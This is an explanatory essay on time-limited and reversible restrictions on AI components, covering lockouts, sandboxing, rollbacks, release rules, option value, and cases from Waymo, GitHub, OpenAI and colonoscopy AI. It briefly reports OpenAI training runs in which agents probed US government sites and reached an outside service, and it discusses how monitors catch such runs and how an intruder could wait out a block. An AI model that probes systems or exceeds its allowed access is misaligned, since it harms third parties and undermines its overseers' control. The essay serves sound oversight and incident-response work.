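# Time-limited and reversible restrictions on AI components

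## What it means to restrict an AI component

Organisations that run AI systems sometimes have to stop one, cut it off from a network or remove some of its permissions. A time-limited restriction ends at a set moment unless someone renews it. A reversible restriction can be lifted, so that the system goes back to work in a known good state. Both ideas are older than AI. Stock exchanges halt trading for a fixed number of minutes when prices fall too fast, and a factory machine stays off after an emergency stop until a worker resets it.

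At a hypothetical water utility, an AI agent schedules the pumps. Every hour it reads the tank levels, the demand forecast and the price of electricity, then writes new start and stop times into the control system. Early one Saturday, a monitoring program counts forty schedule changes in one minute, where two or three are normal, and revokes the agent's login. The night operator switches the pumps to the fixed timetable the utility used before it bought the agent, and the water keeps flowing. On Monday the vendor reports that the burst was probably a harmless retry after a network fault. The operations manager assumes the security team will restore the login, while the security team waits for operations to ask. The utility's alarm procedure explains how to cut the agent off but not how to bring it back, so six weeks later the agent is still off, although nobody decided to keep it off, and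 the electricity bill is higher.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies have published advice for plants like this one. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers systems that control physical processes, including wastewater treatment. The agencies advise owners to keep an inventory of AI components and whatever relies on them, define a known good state, set thresholds at which the plant defaults to non-AI systems, and plan how to bypass or replace the AI when it fails. They would probably object to the invented agent, since they want a human in the loop wherever AI actively controls a plant. They also warn that it can be hard to work out why a model did what it did, which makes recovery take longer. The utility's managers face the same difficulty, since all they have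 to go on is "probably a harmless retry".

### Terms and kinds of restriction

An AI component is a part of a larger system whose behaviour comes from a trained model. The scheduling agent and the driving system in a robotaxi are AI components, but the pumps and a monitoring program that only counts changes per minute are not. A restriction is any measure that stops an automated component or narrows what it may do, where it may act or what it may reach. Containment is a restriction that isolates a component so that a fault or a compromise cannot spread. One form of containment is sandboxing, which *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) defines as running each model or tool inside explicit limits, partly to reduce the damage a faulty or malicious one can do.

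A fallback is whatever takes over a component's work while the component is restricted, which may be a person, simpler software or nothing at all. The utility was lucky to have kept its old timetable as a fallback. Fallbacks also deteriorate, and CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely on AI can lose the skill of running equipment by hand.

The most drastic restriction is to stop the component completely. The trade publication TechTarget describes a hard stop for software agents that immediately ends their processes and network connections and revokes their keys. Stopping an agent can also cause harm. In *MI9*, a scheme for supervising software agents as they run, Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) point out that stopping a trading agent halfway through a job may leave positions unhedged, meaning exposed to losses that another trade was supposed to offset. They would try milder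 steps first.

Network isolation cuts a component's connections but leaves it running. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October 2026 with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

A component can also keep its connections but lose some of its tools, or only its permission to change things. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the same model may have read-only access to a database in one deployment and write access in another. An operator can therefore remove a tool and later restore it without changing the model. For laboratories with large shared instruments, *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends a gateway through which agents can read a named set of control channels and write only to those that a given job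 requires. An agent's scripts have to go through the same controls, because a script with its own connection to the hardware would bypass them. With this kind of restriction, the water utility's agent could have kept proposing schedules that Saturday while the operator entered the good ones by hand.

Other restrictions narrow the range in which a component operates. A robotaxi company can keep its cars off freeways but leave them on city streets, as Waymo has done. The range can also be numerical. The utility might let its agent choose pump speeds only within a band that has caused no trouble for years. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* calls this kind of restriction fencing the values that a tool will accept.

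A rollback replaces software, a model or stored state with an earlier saved version. In one of TechTarget's examples, a financial agent that routes transactions wrongly stays blocked until someone restores the last configuration known to work. A rollback also brings back the faults of the older version.

A pause in training restricts a model before it reaches customers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company planned to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for what it does. OpenAI used the time to harden its research environments and widen its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while staff gathered evidence from smaller runs.

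### Who restricts, and how it ends

An automatic monitor acts fastest but on the least information, such as a spending limit, a rate of requests, or forty schedule changes in a minute. An operator can consider the context, such as a burst main that might make forty changes reasonable, but has to be awake and looking at the right screen. The developer can act on every copy of a component at once, or on a model that only its own staff use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case of the latter, in which internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring, and then restored access in limited form.

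An authority can restrict an AI component whether or not its developer agrees. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, over sexually explicit and non-consensual images. The blocks applied only in those two countries, and Grok kept running elsewhere.

The person or program that imposes a restriction may be poorly placed to lift it. A program that counts schedule changes can't assess whether a repaired agent is fit to return. The Independent's *Indonesia lets Elon Musk's Grok back online under tight supervision* describes a case where the roles were clear. Indonesia's communications ministry imposed the block, Musk's company X Corp reported its fixes, and the ministry committed to testing them. At the water utility, a program had imposed the restriction, and no person had taken over responsibility for it.

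A restriction can end in four ways: by the clock, when a condition comes true, by a person's decision, or never.

A restriction expires when it ends at a set time. The block on the utility's agent, for instance, might lapse at eight on Monday morning unless the shift supervisor renews it. This is a lease, meaning a permission or restriction that runs for a fixed time and lapses without renewal. A restriction that only turned out to be short does not count. For example, the training pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI wrote of taking "the time necessary" for its August safeguards rather than a fixed time.

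A latch is a restriction that stays in force until an authorised person or a satisfied condition releases it. The utility could set a condition for the agent's return that anyone can check, such as seven days of read-only schedules in which no pump would have run outside its limits. Conditions in practice are often looser. In September 2026 OpenAI halted training for the second time in three months and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Condon's (2026) Associated Press report, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Because the test is the company's own confidence, this condition is in effect a decision by the people who run the company. The pause ended after 11 days, following a round of security tests and repairs, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training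 after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A narrower restriction, the block on internet access, took its place.

A release can be partial or conditional. Indonesia let Grok back under supervision and kept the option of suspending it again. After its July security incident, OpenAI went through its research workloads one at a time, and some resumed while others waited for further changes. A staged return is a release in steps of increasing size, each with a test that can stop the next step.

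Some restrictions are permanent. OpenAI chose a permanent one for the model in a September incident. The model will not go back into training, and a new run is to replace it, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax's report *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The utility's agent was also heading for a permanent restriction, but nobody had chosen it. A deliberate ban and a forgotten block look alike from outside, which is a good reason to record which one applies.

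### Expiry and reversibility

A restriction's expiry, which is when it stops, is easy to confuse with its reversibility, which is whether people can lift it and return the component to service in a known good state.

A restriction that expires on time may still leave damage behind. Suppose the old timetable had let a hilltop tank run dry on Sunday. The agent's login would come back at eight on Monday as planned, but the households on the hill would have spent a day without water. The utility could not undo that. It could only offer compensation, a new action that offsets the effect, such as a credit on the water bill. The agent may also be worse off when it returns, because the records it uses for forecasts are missing two days.

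The utility had the opposite case. Its restriction was easy to reverse, since restoring a login takes one command, but it stayed in place for six weeks. Reversibility also depends on the access, tools, credentials and people needed to lift the restriction, which engineers might call the revert path. If the only administrator who can reissue the agent's login leaves in week five, the block becomes much harder to reverse, even though the block itself hasn't changed.

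Restricting a component does not undo what it has already done. Neither keeping nor lifting the restriction changes the forty schedule entries that the agent had already written. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* describes write staging, in which an agent's changes wait in a draft layer until someone promotes them to the real record. With staging, the night operator could have discarded the forty entries before they reached a pump.

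### The two errors

Anyone who restricts AI components will sometimes restrict a sound one or leave a faulty one unrestricted. Restricting a sound component loses whatever advantage it had over its fallback, and the switch itself causes disruption. A faulty component left unrestricted can do harm until someone steps in, which may be long after the alarm. According to Mediafax, in the September incident at OpenAI, the monitoring system took about 15 minutes to catch a training run reaching an outside service, and a human reviewer started work three minutes later, but the run went on until about two and a half hours had passed.

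How often each error occurs depends on how good the alarm is and how rare faults are. CISA and its partners tell operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones, and an invented example shows why. Suppose the scheduling agent is faulty in one hour out of every 1,000, and the monitor catches 99 per cent of the faulty hours but wrongly fires in 1 per cent of the sound ones. Over 100,000 hours, it catches 99 of the 100 faulty hours and raises 999 false alarms in the 99,900 sound ones. Although the monitor is right 99 per cent of the time, only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or 9 per cent, are real, and the rest cut off a sound agent.

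This arithmetic is a reason to give restricted components a way to have their restrictions lifted, since most of them were not faulty. Someone still has to investigate the alarm, because it raises the chance that the agent is faulty from 0.1 per cent to 9 per cent, some ninety times higher.

Developers disagree about whether it is worse to halt legitimate work or to miss a violation when they cannot avoid both errors. Wang and colleagues designed their rule checker to miss some violations when events reach it late, but never to halt legitimate work because of the delay, since they think a wrongful halt is often the worse mistake. OpenAI defaults to pausing. When its monitoring raises a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. Both choices are defensible, because a bank that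 halts a sound workflow can lose money within minutes, whereas a training run can usually wait, and the models that worried OpenAI might have had dangerous skill at cyberattack.

The same two errors are possible when deciding whether to lift a restriction. A sound component may stay restricted longer than necessary, or a faulty one may be released. A timer alone doesn't indicate whether the component is sound or faulty.

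### Permissions that expire and restrictions that expire

Time limits are common in computer security, but many of them apply to permissions. Wang and colleagues set an expiry on permissions that one agent passes to another. In another of their examples, a manager must approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds, or the system can treat the transfer as a violation. In both cases, the agent is allowed to do less if nobody acts.

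An expiring restriction gives the component more freedom if nobody renews it, whereas an expiring permission gives it less. Suppose the utility grants its agent write access for 24 hours at a time. If the shift supervisor forgets to renew it, the agent stops writing and the old timetable takes over. If the agent is instead under a 24-hour block and she forgets to renew that, the agent starts writing again, whether or not anyone has found out what happened on Saturday.

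The usual argument for short-lived permissions, that a forgotten one does no lasting harm, does not apply to short-lived restrictions. If the utility forgets a restriction, an expiry date keeps it from losing a sound agent for six weeks, but would also let a faulty one back in on Monday morning. The utility could combine the two kinds of time limit by having the block expire into a read-only login, then granting write access one day at a time.

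## Why a restriction should have an end

The case for giving a restriction an end date rests on four premises: people impose emergency restrictions in haste and on weak evidence, the evidence improves afterwards, the restriction does more harm the longer it lasts, and people do not reliably come back to remove it. If all four are true, the component should return to service by default after a set time, or at least someone should have to decide again whether to keep it restricted.

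### The four premises

Emergency restrictions tend to be imposed before the facts are known. *The Forgotten Factor* (2023), a paper on responding to attacks by the security company WithSecure, describes an everyday incident in which a security team isolated a malware-infected device and reset the user's passwords before it was clear what the malware had done. That was sensible, and so was cutting off the water utility's agent after forty schedule changes in a minute. But a decision based on so little information deserves a second look. Haste is no reason for an end date when a restriction follows a long inquiry, as it would if the utility's engineers blocked the agent only after spending a month establishing that it misreads one type of tank sensor.

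Whoever imposes a restriction can at least record whether it is meant to be temporary or permanent. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-61* summarises an older revision of the US standards institute's guide to handling security incidents. One of its criteria for choosing a containment measure is how long the measure should last, and the options are an emergency workaround, a temporary measure or a permanent one.

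Evidence usually improves too, since logs survive and vendors investigate, but it may not be reassuring. About 9 per cent of the alarms from the utility's monitor are real. A perfect investigation of 100 such alarms would clear the agent 91 times and find a fault 9 times, so the average probability of a fault would still be 9 per cent. The utility can use the investigation to decide when to release the agent, but that is no reason to release an agent that nobody has investigated. Better evidence is therefore a reason to decide again. The argument for automatic release depends instead on the hazard tending to go away by itself, as when a network recovers or a surge in traffic passes.

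The third premise is true of the total cost, which rises every hour if the component was worth running. But the utility can't recover money it has already lost, so a rising total is not in itself a reason to lift the restriction. That decision depends on whether the next hour of restriction will cost more than it prevents. The hourly cost rises if work piles up or the agent's forecasts go stale, and falls if the operators get better at running the pumps without the agent, which is likely if they were out of practice when the block began.

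The utility that forgot a restriction for six weeks, used to illustrate the fourth premise, is invented, but *When protections outlive their purpose*, from the software-hosting company GitHub, describes emergency traffic rules there that stayed in force until users complained. One plausible reason restrictions linger is that whoever restores an agent will have to answer for what it does next, while nobody has to answer for a slightly higher electricity bill. People are more likely to revisit a restriction when it hurts someone with the power to lift it. OpenAI's September training pause, for example, had no end date and was over in 11 days.

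The fourth premise is also a problem for the milder conclusion that someone should have to decide again, because people who forget to lift restrictions will forget to hold reviews too. A review date therefore needs a rule for what happens if no review takes place. Legislatures set such a rule in advance when they pass temporary laws. As Gersen explains in the University of Chicago Law Review, a temporary law ends on its date unless the legislature renews it. Whether a restriction on an AI component should work the same way depends mostly on how quickly the hazard fades.

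### A rule for when to release

Let q be the probability that the hazard is still present, h the harm per hour it would cause if the component ran unrestricted, and c the loss per hour caused by the restriction. Another hour of restriction prevents an expected harm of q·h but causes a loss of c, so the operator should lift the restriction when q·h falls below c.

To turn this into a time limit, the operator has to assume something about how q changes. The simplest assumption is that a hazard still present has the same chance of clearing in every hour. Then q = q0·e^(−λt), where q0 is the probability at the start, t is the number of hours since then, and λ is the rate at which the hazard fades. Setting q·h equal to c and solving for t gives the time limit:

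t = ln(q0·h/c)/λ

Suppose q0 is 0.5, h is $100,000, c is $5,000 and λ is 0.1 per hour, so q halves about every seven hours. At first the restriction prevents $50,000 of expected harm an hour, ten times what it costs. It stops being worth its cost when q falls to 0.05, which takes ln(10)/0.1, or about 23 hours.

| Assumption | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Figures as above | 23 hours |
| Restriction costs twice as much (c = $10,000) | 16 hours |
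| Hazard does ten times the harm (h = $1,000,000) | 46 hours |
| Hazard fades half as fast (λ = 0.05) | 46 hours |
| Hazard fades a tenth as fast (λ = 0.01) | 230 hours |
| Hazard does not fade (λ = 0) | None |

Because of the logarithm, a mistake about money matters much less than a mistake about λ. If the right limit is 46 hours, an operator who underestimates the harm tenfold will set it at 23, and so will one who thinks the hazard fades twice as fast as it does. λ is probably also the hardest figure to know. A utility that had recorded when each past fault cleared could estimate it roughly, but a newly installed agent has no such history.

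The most serious objection to time limits is that the hazard may persist. If the vendor's training causes the agent to misread a sensor, the agent will misread the same sensor next month. Then λ is zero, q stays at 0.5, and every hour of restriction prevents $50,000 of expected harm for $5,000, in the sixth week as much as in the first. No time limit makes sense in this case, because only a repair, or evidence that the fault was never there, can lower q.

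The night operator usually can't tell whether a fault is lasting or passing. Suppose the probability of a lasting fault is p, and the rest of q0 is the probability of a passing one. Over time, q falls towards p but never below it. If p is 2 per cent, the time limit in the example rises from 23 hours to about 28. With these figures, if p is 5 per cent or more, q·h never falls below c, so the restriction should never expire automatically.

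An adversary who waits for the restriction to expire has the same effect on the calculation. Suppose an intruder caused the forty changes by feeding the agent false tank readings, and knows that the block ends at eight on Monday morning. The obvious plan is to do nothing until nine. The operator then learns very little from a quiet weekend, since it would look the same whether the intruder had left or was waiting. Keeping the expiry time secret doesn't help much, because an intruder with access to the readings can see when the agent starts writing schedules again.

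The better reply is that the utility can make waiting out the block useless by changing the agent's credentials and closing the route by which the false readings came in. The end date is the deadline for that work, and the supervisor should renew the block if the work isn't finished.

### Renewals

If a restriction can be renewed, renewal may become routine. A supervisor could sign the form every Monday and keep the agent off indefinitely, in which case the end date would only add paperwork.

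Lawmakers relied heavily on sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless it is renewed, for pandemic restrictions. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022) reports that these clauses are often ineffective at limiting how long emergency laws continue, and it treats the accompanying reviews as central to whether they work. US states that put their own agencies under sunset review have also had mixed results. According to the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, the early reviews probably produced one-time gains by eliminating low-value agencies, but the surviving agencies then learned how to pass a review and the process became routine. Several states repealed their sunset laws or replaced them with softer audits.

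This is decent evidence against expecting much from an end date alone, but weaker evidence against having one. A restriction with no end date also continues without anyone thinking about it, and nobody has to sign for it. At the utility, the security team and the operations manager would at least have seen from a renewal form that each was waiting for the other. The main harm of renewals signed without thought is that a manager who sees a signature every Monday may assume somebody is investigating.

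Under the release rule, with h at $100,000 and c at $5,000, keeping the block makes sense only while the chance of a live hazard is above 5 per cent. Renewal could therefore require the supervisor to write down an estimate of that chance and what has changed since the last one. If the supervisor enters "50 per cent, no change" for the fourth week running, either the fault is a lasting one or nobody is looking into it, and extending the block by another week is the wrong remedy in both cases.

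### Why reversibility lowers the bar

Whether a restriction can be reversed affects the decision to impose it. Let F be the loss from a false alarm (restricting a sound component) and M the loss from a miss (leaving a faulty component running). If the probability of a fault is p, restricting the component has an expected loss of (1 − p)·F, and leaving it alone has an expected loss of p·M. The two are equal when p = F/(F + M), so the operator should restrict the component whenever p is higher than that.

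Suppose a miss costs $1,000,000, which is ten hours of harm at the earlier rate. If a false alarm keeps the agent off for ten hours at $5,000 an hour, F is $50,000 and the threshold is about 4.8 per cent. If the utility can recognise a false alarm and restore the agent within an hour, F drops to $5,000 and the threshold to about 0.5 per cent. Quick reversal therefore lets the utility act on much weaker signs of trouble. An alarm with a 2 per cent chance of being real would justify a restriction in the second case but not in the first.

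Giving a restriction an end also saves money when alarms are already worth acting on. Over 100,000 hours, the utility's monitor raised 999 false alarms and 99 real ones. At $50,000 each, the false alarms would cost about $50 million, which is less than the $99 million of harm the utility could prevent by acting on the real ones. At $5,000 each, the false alarms would cost about $5 million.

The same reasoning is standard in machine learning. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. In Elkan's example, the bank loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2 per cent if it approves an honest one. It gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing an honest one. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud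 is above 3.8 per cent, but a $10 payment only if the chance is above about 40 per cent.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probability thresholds for a doctor who suspects a disease. Below the lower threshold the doctor should withhold treatment, above the higher one the doctor should treat at once, and between them the doctor should test first. A short, reversible restriction on an AI component can serve the same purpose as the test, because it limits the harm while someone finds out whether the fault is real.

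F falls only if people can quickly tell false alarms from real ones. If the utility restores the agent after an hour every time, false alarms do little harm, but a faulty agent also comes back, and so does the harm from missing the fault. When each restriction does little harm, operators may also trigger so many that the small harms add up or staff stop taking the restrictions seriously.

### Option value

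A further argument for reversible restrictions comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied choices such as whether to develop a piece of wild land when the benefits are uncertain and the development cannot be undone. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model in its simplest form. There are two periods, and at the start of the second the owner learns what the land is worth if developed and if preserved. The owner can use this information to choose between the two only if the land was not developed in the first period.

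Call the second-period benefits D if the land is developed and P if it is preserved, and write E for an average over everything that might turn out to be true. A conventional cost-benefit analysis values waiting at max(E[D], E[P]), the better of the two averages. But the owner who waits will pick the better use in each case, so waiting is really worth E[max(D, P)], which is never smaller. The difference is the option value:

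option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

The result doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk. It comes only from being able to use the information when it arrives.

An operator who suspects an AI component is faulty faces a similar choice if one option is to scrap it, by cancelling the contract or deleting the trained model. Suppose the component is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A sound one would bring in $400,000 over its remaining life, and a faulty one would do $600,000 of damage. Running it would lose $100,000 on average, and scrapping it would neither gain nor lose anything, so an operator who must decide today should scrap it. If the operator can instead suspend it until an investigation gives a clear answer, there is a 50% chance that it proves sound and earns $400,000, and it can be scrapped if it proves faulty. The option value of suspending it is therefore $200,000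 on average. Even if the suspension costs $50,000, it is worth $150,000 more than scrapping the component immediately.

Claude Henry published the same idea in 1974, in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty*, as the "irreversibility effect". Someone who expects to know more before the next decision should take a less irreversible position now. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) tested this on people who made a portfolio choice first and an investment choice later. They found strong support for it, so at least some people do behave this way.

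Option value can also favor a restriction, because the harm it prevents may be irreversible too, for instance if the faulty agent contaminates a water supply. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two kinds of irreversibility that work in opposite directions. Unrecoverable costs are a reason to wait before adopting a policy, while irreparable damage is a reason to adopt it early, even when a conventional analysis finds it uneconomical.

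The example shows this if the chance that the component is faulty is only 10 per cent and the $600,000 is irreversible damage. Running the component is then worth $300,000 on average, so a manager who has to make a final decision today should leave it on. Suspending it until the investigation is over is worth $360,000, less the $50,000 cost of the suspension. The option value is therefore $60,000, just enough to justify the suspension, and this time it counts against leaving the component on. If the chance of a fault were below about 8 per cent, the suspension would cost more than it was worth.

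Which irreversibility matters more depends on the case. Pindyck reports economist Charles Kolstad's finding that, when a policy has unrecoverable costs, uncertainty may raise or lower the best level of early emissions. In *Reflections on Irreversibility*, Fisher (2000) describes later work with Urvashi Narain in which pollution raises the risk of catastrophe. In their model, the irreversible accumulation of pollution tends to matter more, and irreversible investment less, than in Kolstad's. Fisher also warns against ruling out all irreversible decisions, because irreversibility is only one part of the balance of costs and benefits.

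Permanent measures need stronger justification. In one of Pindyck's models, society can pay once to end a polluting activity for good, while the damage per unit of pollution changes unpredictably. Uncertainty multiplies the level of damage at which society should pay by γ/(γ − 1), where γ depends on the discount rate and on the trend and volatility of the damage. With a 4 per cent discount rate, no trend and 20 per cent annual volatility, γ is 2, so society should wait until the damage is twice what would otherwise justify the cost. A permanent ban on an AI component is a similar commitment, but the factor of two depends on the figures chosen and is not an estimate for AI.

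All of this assumes that waiting brings information. The OECD's account of option value for cost-benefit analysts lists the chance to learn more as a separate condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Once the investigators have nothing left to check, a suspension has no option value, and the manager should repair the component, return it to service unchanged or retire it. This is a reason to set an end date even when the hazard doesn't fade.

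Fisher and Hanemann (1985) note in *Quasi-Option Value* that in Arrow and Fisher's model, information arrives with time whatever the owner decides. A switched-off component may not fit that model, since it produces no new behaviour to study. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, considers the opposite case, in which only an irreversible commitment, such as releasing genetically modified organisms, can produce the information. The irreversibility effect may then disappear.

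The utility could face a milder version of this if its engineers had read every log and still didn't know whether the agent was faulty. Suppose the chance of a lasting fault is 50 per cent, and one hour of supervised running would settle the question at a cost of $50,000 in expected harm. Half the time, the trial shows that the agent is sound, which saves $5,000 for every hour it would otherwise have stayed off. The trial is therefore worth running if the block would have lasted more than about 20 hours longer, provided that the utility can put right any damage done in that hour. Running the agent read-only would cost even less, if the fault shows up in the schedules it proposes.

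## What goes wrong when a restriction stays

The release rule combines all the harm a restriction does per hour into one figure, c. For the water utility, c was mostly a higher electricity bill. Other restrictions block the wrong people, leave a machine stopped somewhere dangerous, hand its work to people who are out of practice, break software that relied on it, or push users towards tools that nobody monitors. Some of these harms grow the longer the restriction lasts, but others may be worst on the first day.

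### Old rules and new traffic

The emergency rules that GitHub forgot to remove became more harmful over time. They applied to website traffic, but a filter on an AI agent's requests could go wrong in the same way.

In January 2026, GitHub reported that rules written to block past attacks had come to block some ordinary visitors who were not logged in. Its engineers had left the rules in place after the attacks, and these visitors got "too many requests" errors after only following a link or reading a few pages. The rules blocked only requests that matched both a suspicious technical fingerprint and logic specific to GitHub's platform. Of the requests that matched a suspicious fingerprint, 0.5 to 0.9 per cent also matched the platform logic.

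In the hour before the clean-up, the rules wrongly blocked 3 to 4 of every 100,000 requests. A figure that low could easily go unnoticed in the site's overall error rate, and GitHub found out from complaints on social media. The problem may have been much more noticeable to the people affected, because the rules blocked every request that matched both parts. A visitor whose browser kept matching would have seen the error every time.

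Finding the cause also took work, because GitHub can block a request at several layers of its infrastructure and the layers keep logs in different formats. The engineers had to trace the complaints through two sets of logs to find the rules responsible. They then compared what each rule was blocking with what its author had meant it to block, deleted the rules that no longer served a purpose, and kept the ones that still protected against a current threat. GitHub now intends to treat emergency rules as temporary by default and to make one permanent only by a deliberate, documented decision.

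GitHub did not publish the age of the rules or the number of people they affected, so its account doesn't show how quickly a rule becomes outdated. The water utility could run into the same problem. Suppose it had responded to the Saturday incident with a rule that cuts off any program making more than ten schedule changes a minute. Two years later it opens a new pumping station, and a normal hourly update now takes twelve changes. The rule starts cutting off an agent that is working correctly every hour, although neither the rule nor the agent has changed.

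### Stopped in the wrong place

Stopping a machine is a safe response only if the machine is safe when stopped. A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane, for example, blocks the vehicles behind it.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it can cross safely, and waits for the answer. While it waits, the car is under a latch, which the assistant releases. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

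Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in requests to the assistants left some cars waiting in the road. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that the first signals failed around noon and that the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to arrive far faster than usual and the assistants fell behind. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and told the cars to park or return to their depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

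A small shortage of assistants can cause long waits. Waymo has not published its figures, but suppose assistants can answer 10 requests a minute and 12 arrive. The queue then grows by two every minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting, and the next car to join will wait 12 minutes. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the streets could require freeing particular cars first.

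Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm, and it logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car eventually drove on by itself after over 96 per cent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. The total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, so it overstates how often cars got stuck at dark signals. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes the total as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a March 2026 city hearing, but the figure counts stops rather than cars.

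Where a few of the cars stopped matters more than how many stopped. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. The people who could have released the cars were too busy to answer the phone. The Voice of San Francisco reported from the hearing that the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold.

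Waymo declined to say at the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators it has per car. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the evening's gridlock came from the robotaxis rather than the unlit traffic lights.

The company has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. A timer that let a car cross after two minutes without an answer would have been a cruder fix, because the car would be crossing at junctions where its software had low confidence. It would be safer for the car to pull out of the lane and wait, if there is room.

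### A fallback out of practice

When people have to take work back because of a restriction, the result depends on whether they can still do it. The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent)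 afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The doctors' workload also changed during the study. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through, which left the clinics free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload alone could have lowered the detection rate. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only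 have changed their habits.

Another reason for doubt is that in the second period the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients even with the AI switched on, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Doctors who have come to rely on the AI might do worse even while using it, but so might doctors in a hurry. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination without AI hardly changed between the two periods.

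van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, accept that something changed but call it "skill reallocation". When a tool takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to others. In their view this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for trials to find out whether the effect is genuine.

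Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, also took part in a Norwegian trial that measured what happens after the AI is gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

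| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it arrived. A modest decline is still possible, because for the experienced doctors the odds of finding a polyp afterwards could have been anywhere from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase.

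Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors still had the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it at all, so the effect may wear off once the tool is gone. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a three-year study at one Japanese centre, also found no decline in detection without AI, even though half the examination units kept the tool.

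*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese results, points out that doctors found invasive cancer at more than double the rate without AI as with it. It suggests that the AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths. If so, going back to colonoscopy without AI could even be an improvement. However, the Japanese study did not randomise its patients, so the groups may have differed in ways that the matching missed.

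There is therefore little direct evidence that AI weakens clinicians' skills. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that provided any, the Polish one. Outside medicine, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes experiments in which people had AI help with a series of problems and then lost it. In a reading task with 168 participants, those who had started with AI solved 76 per cent of the last three problems without it, compared with 89 per cent for those who had never had it. They also skipped more problems. These results cover only the first minutes after the AI was removed, so they can't show whether people would have recovered by the next day.

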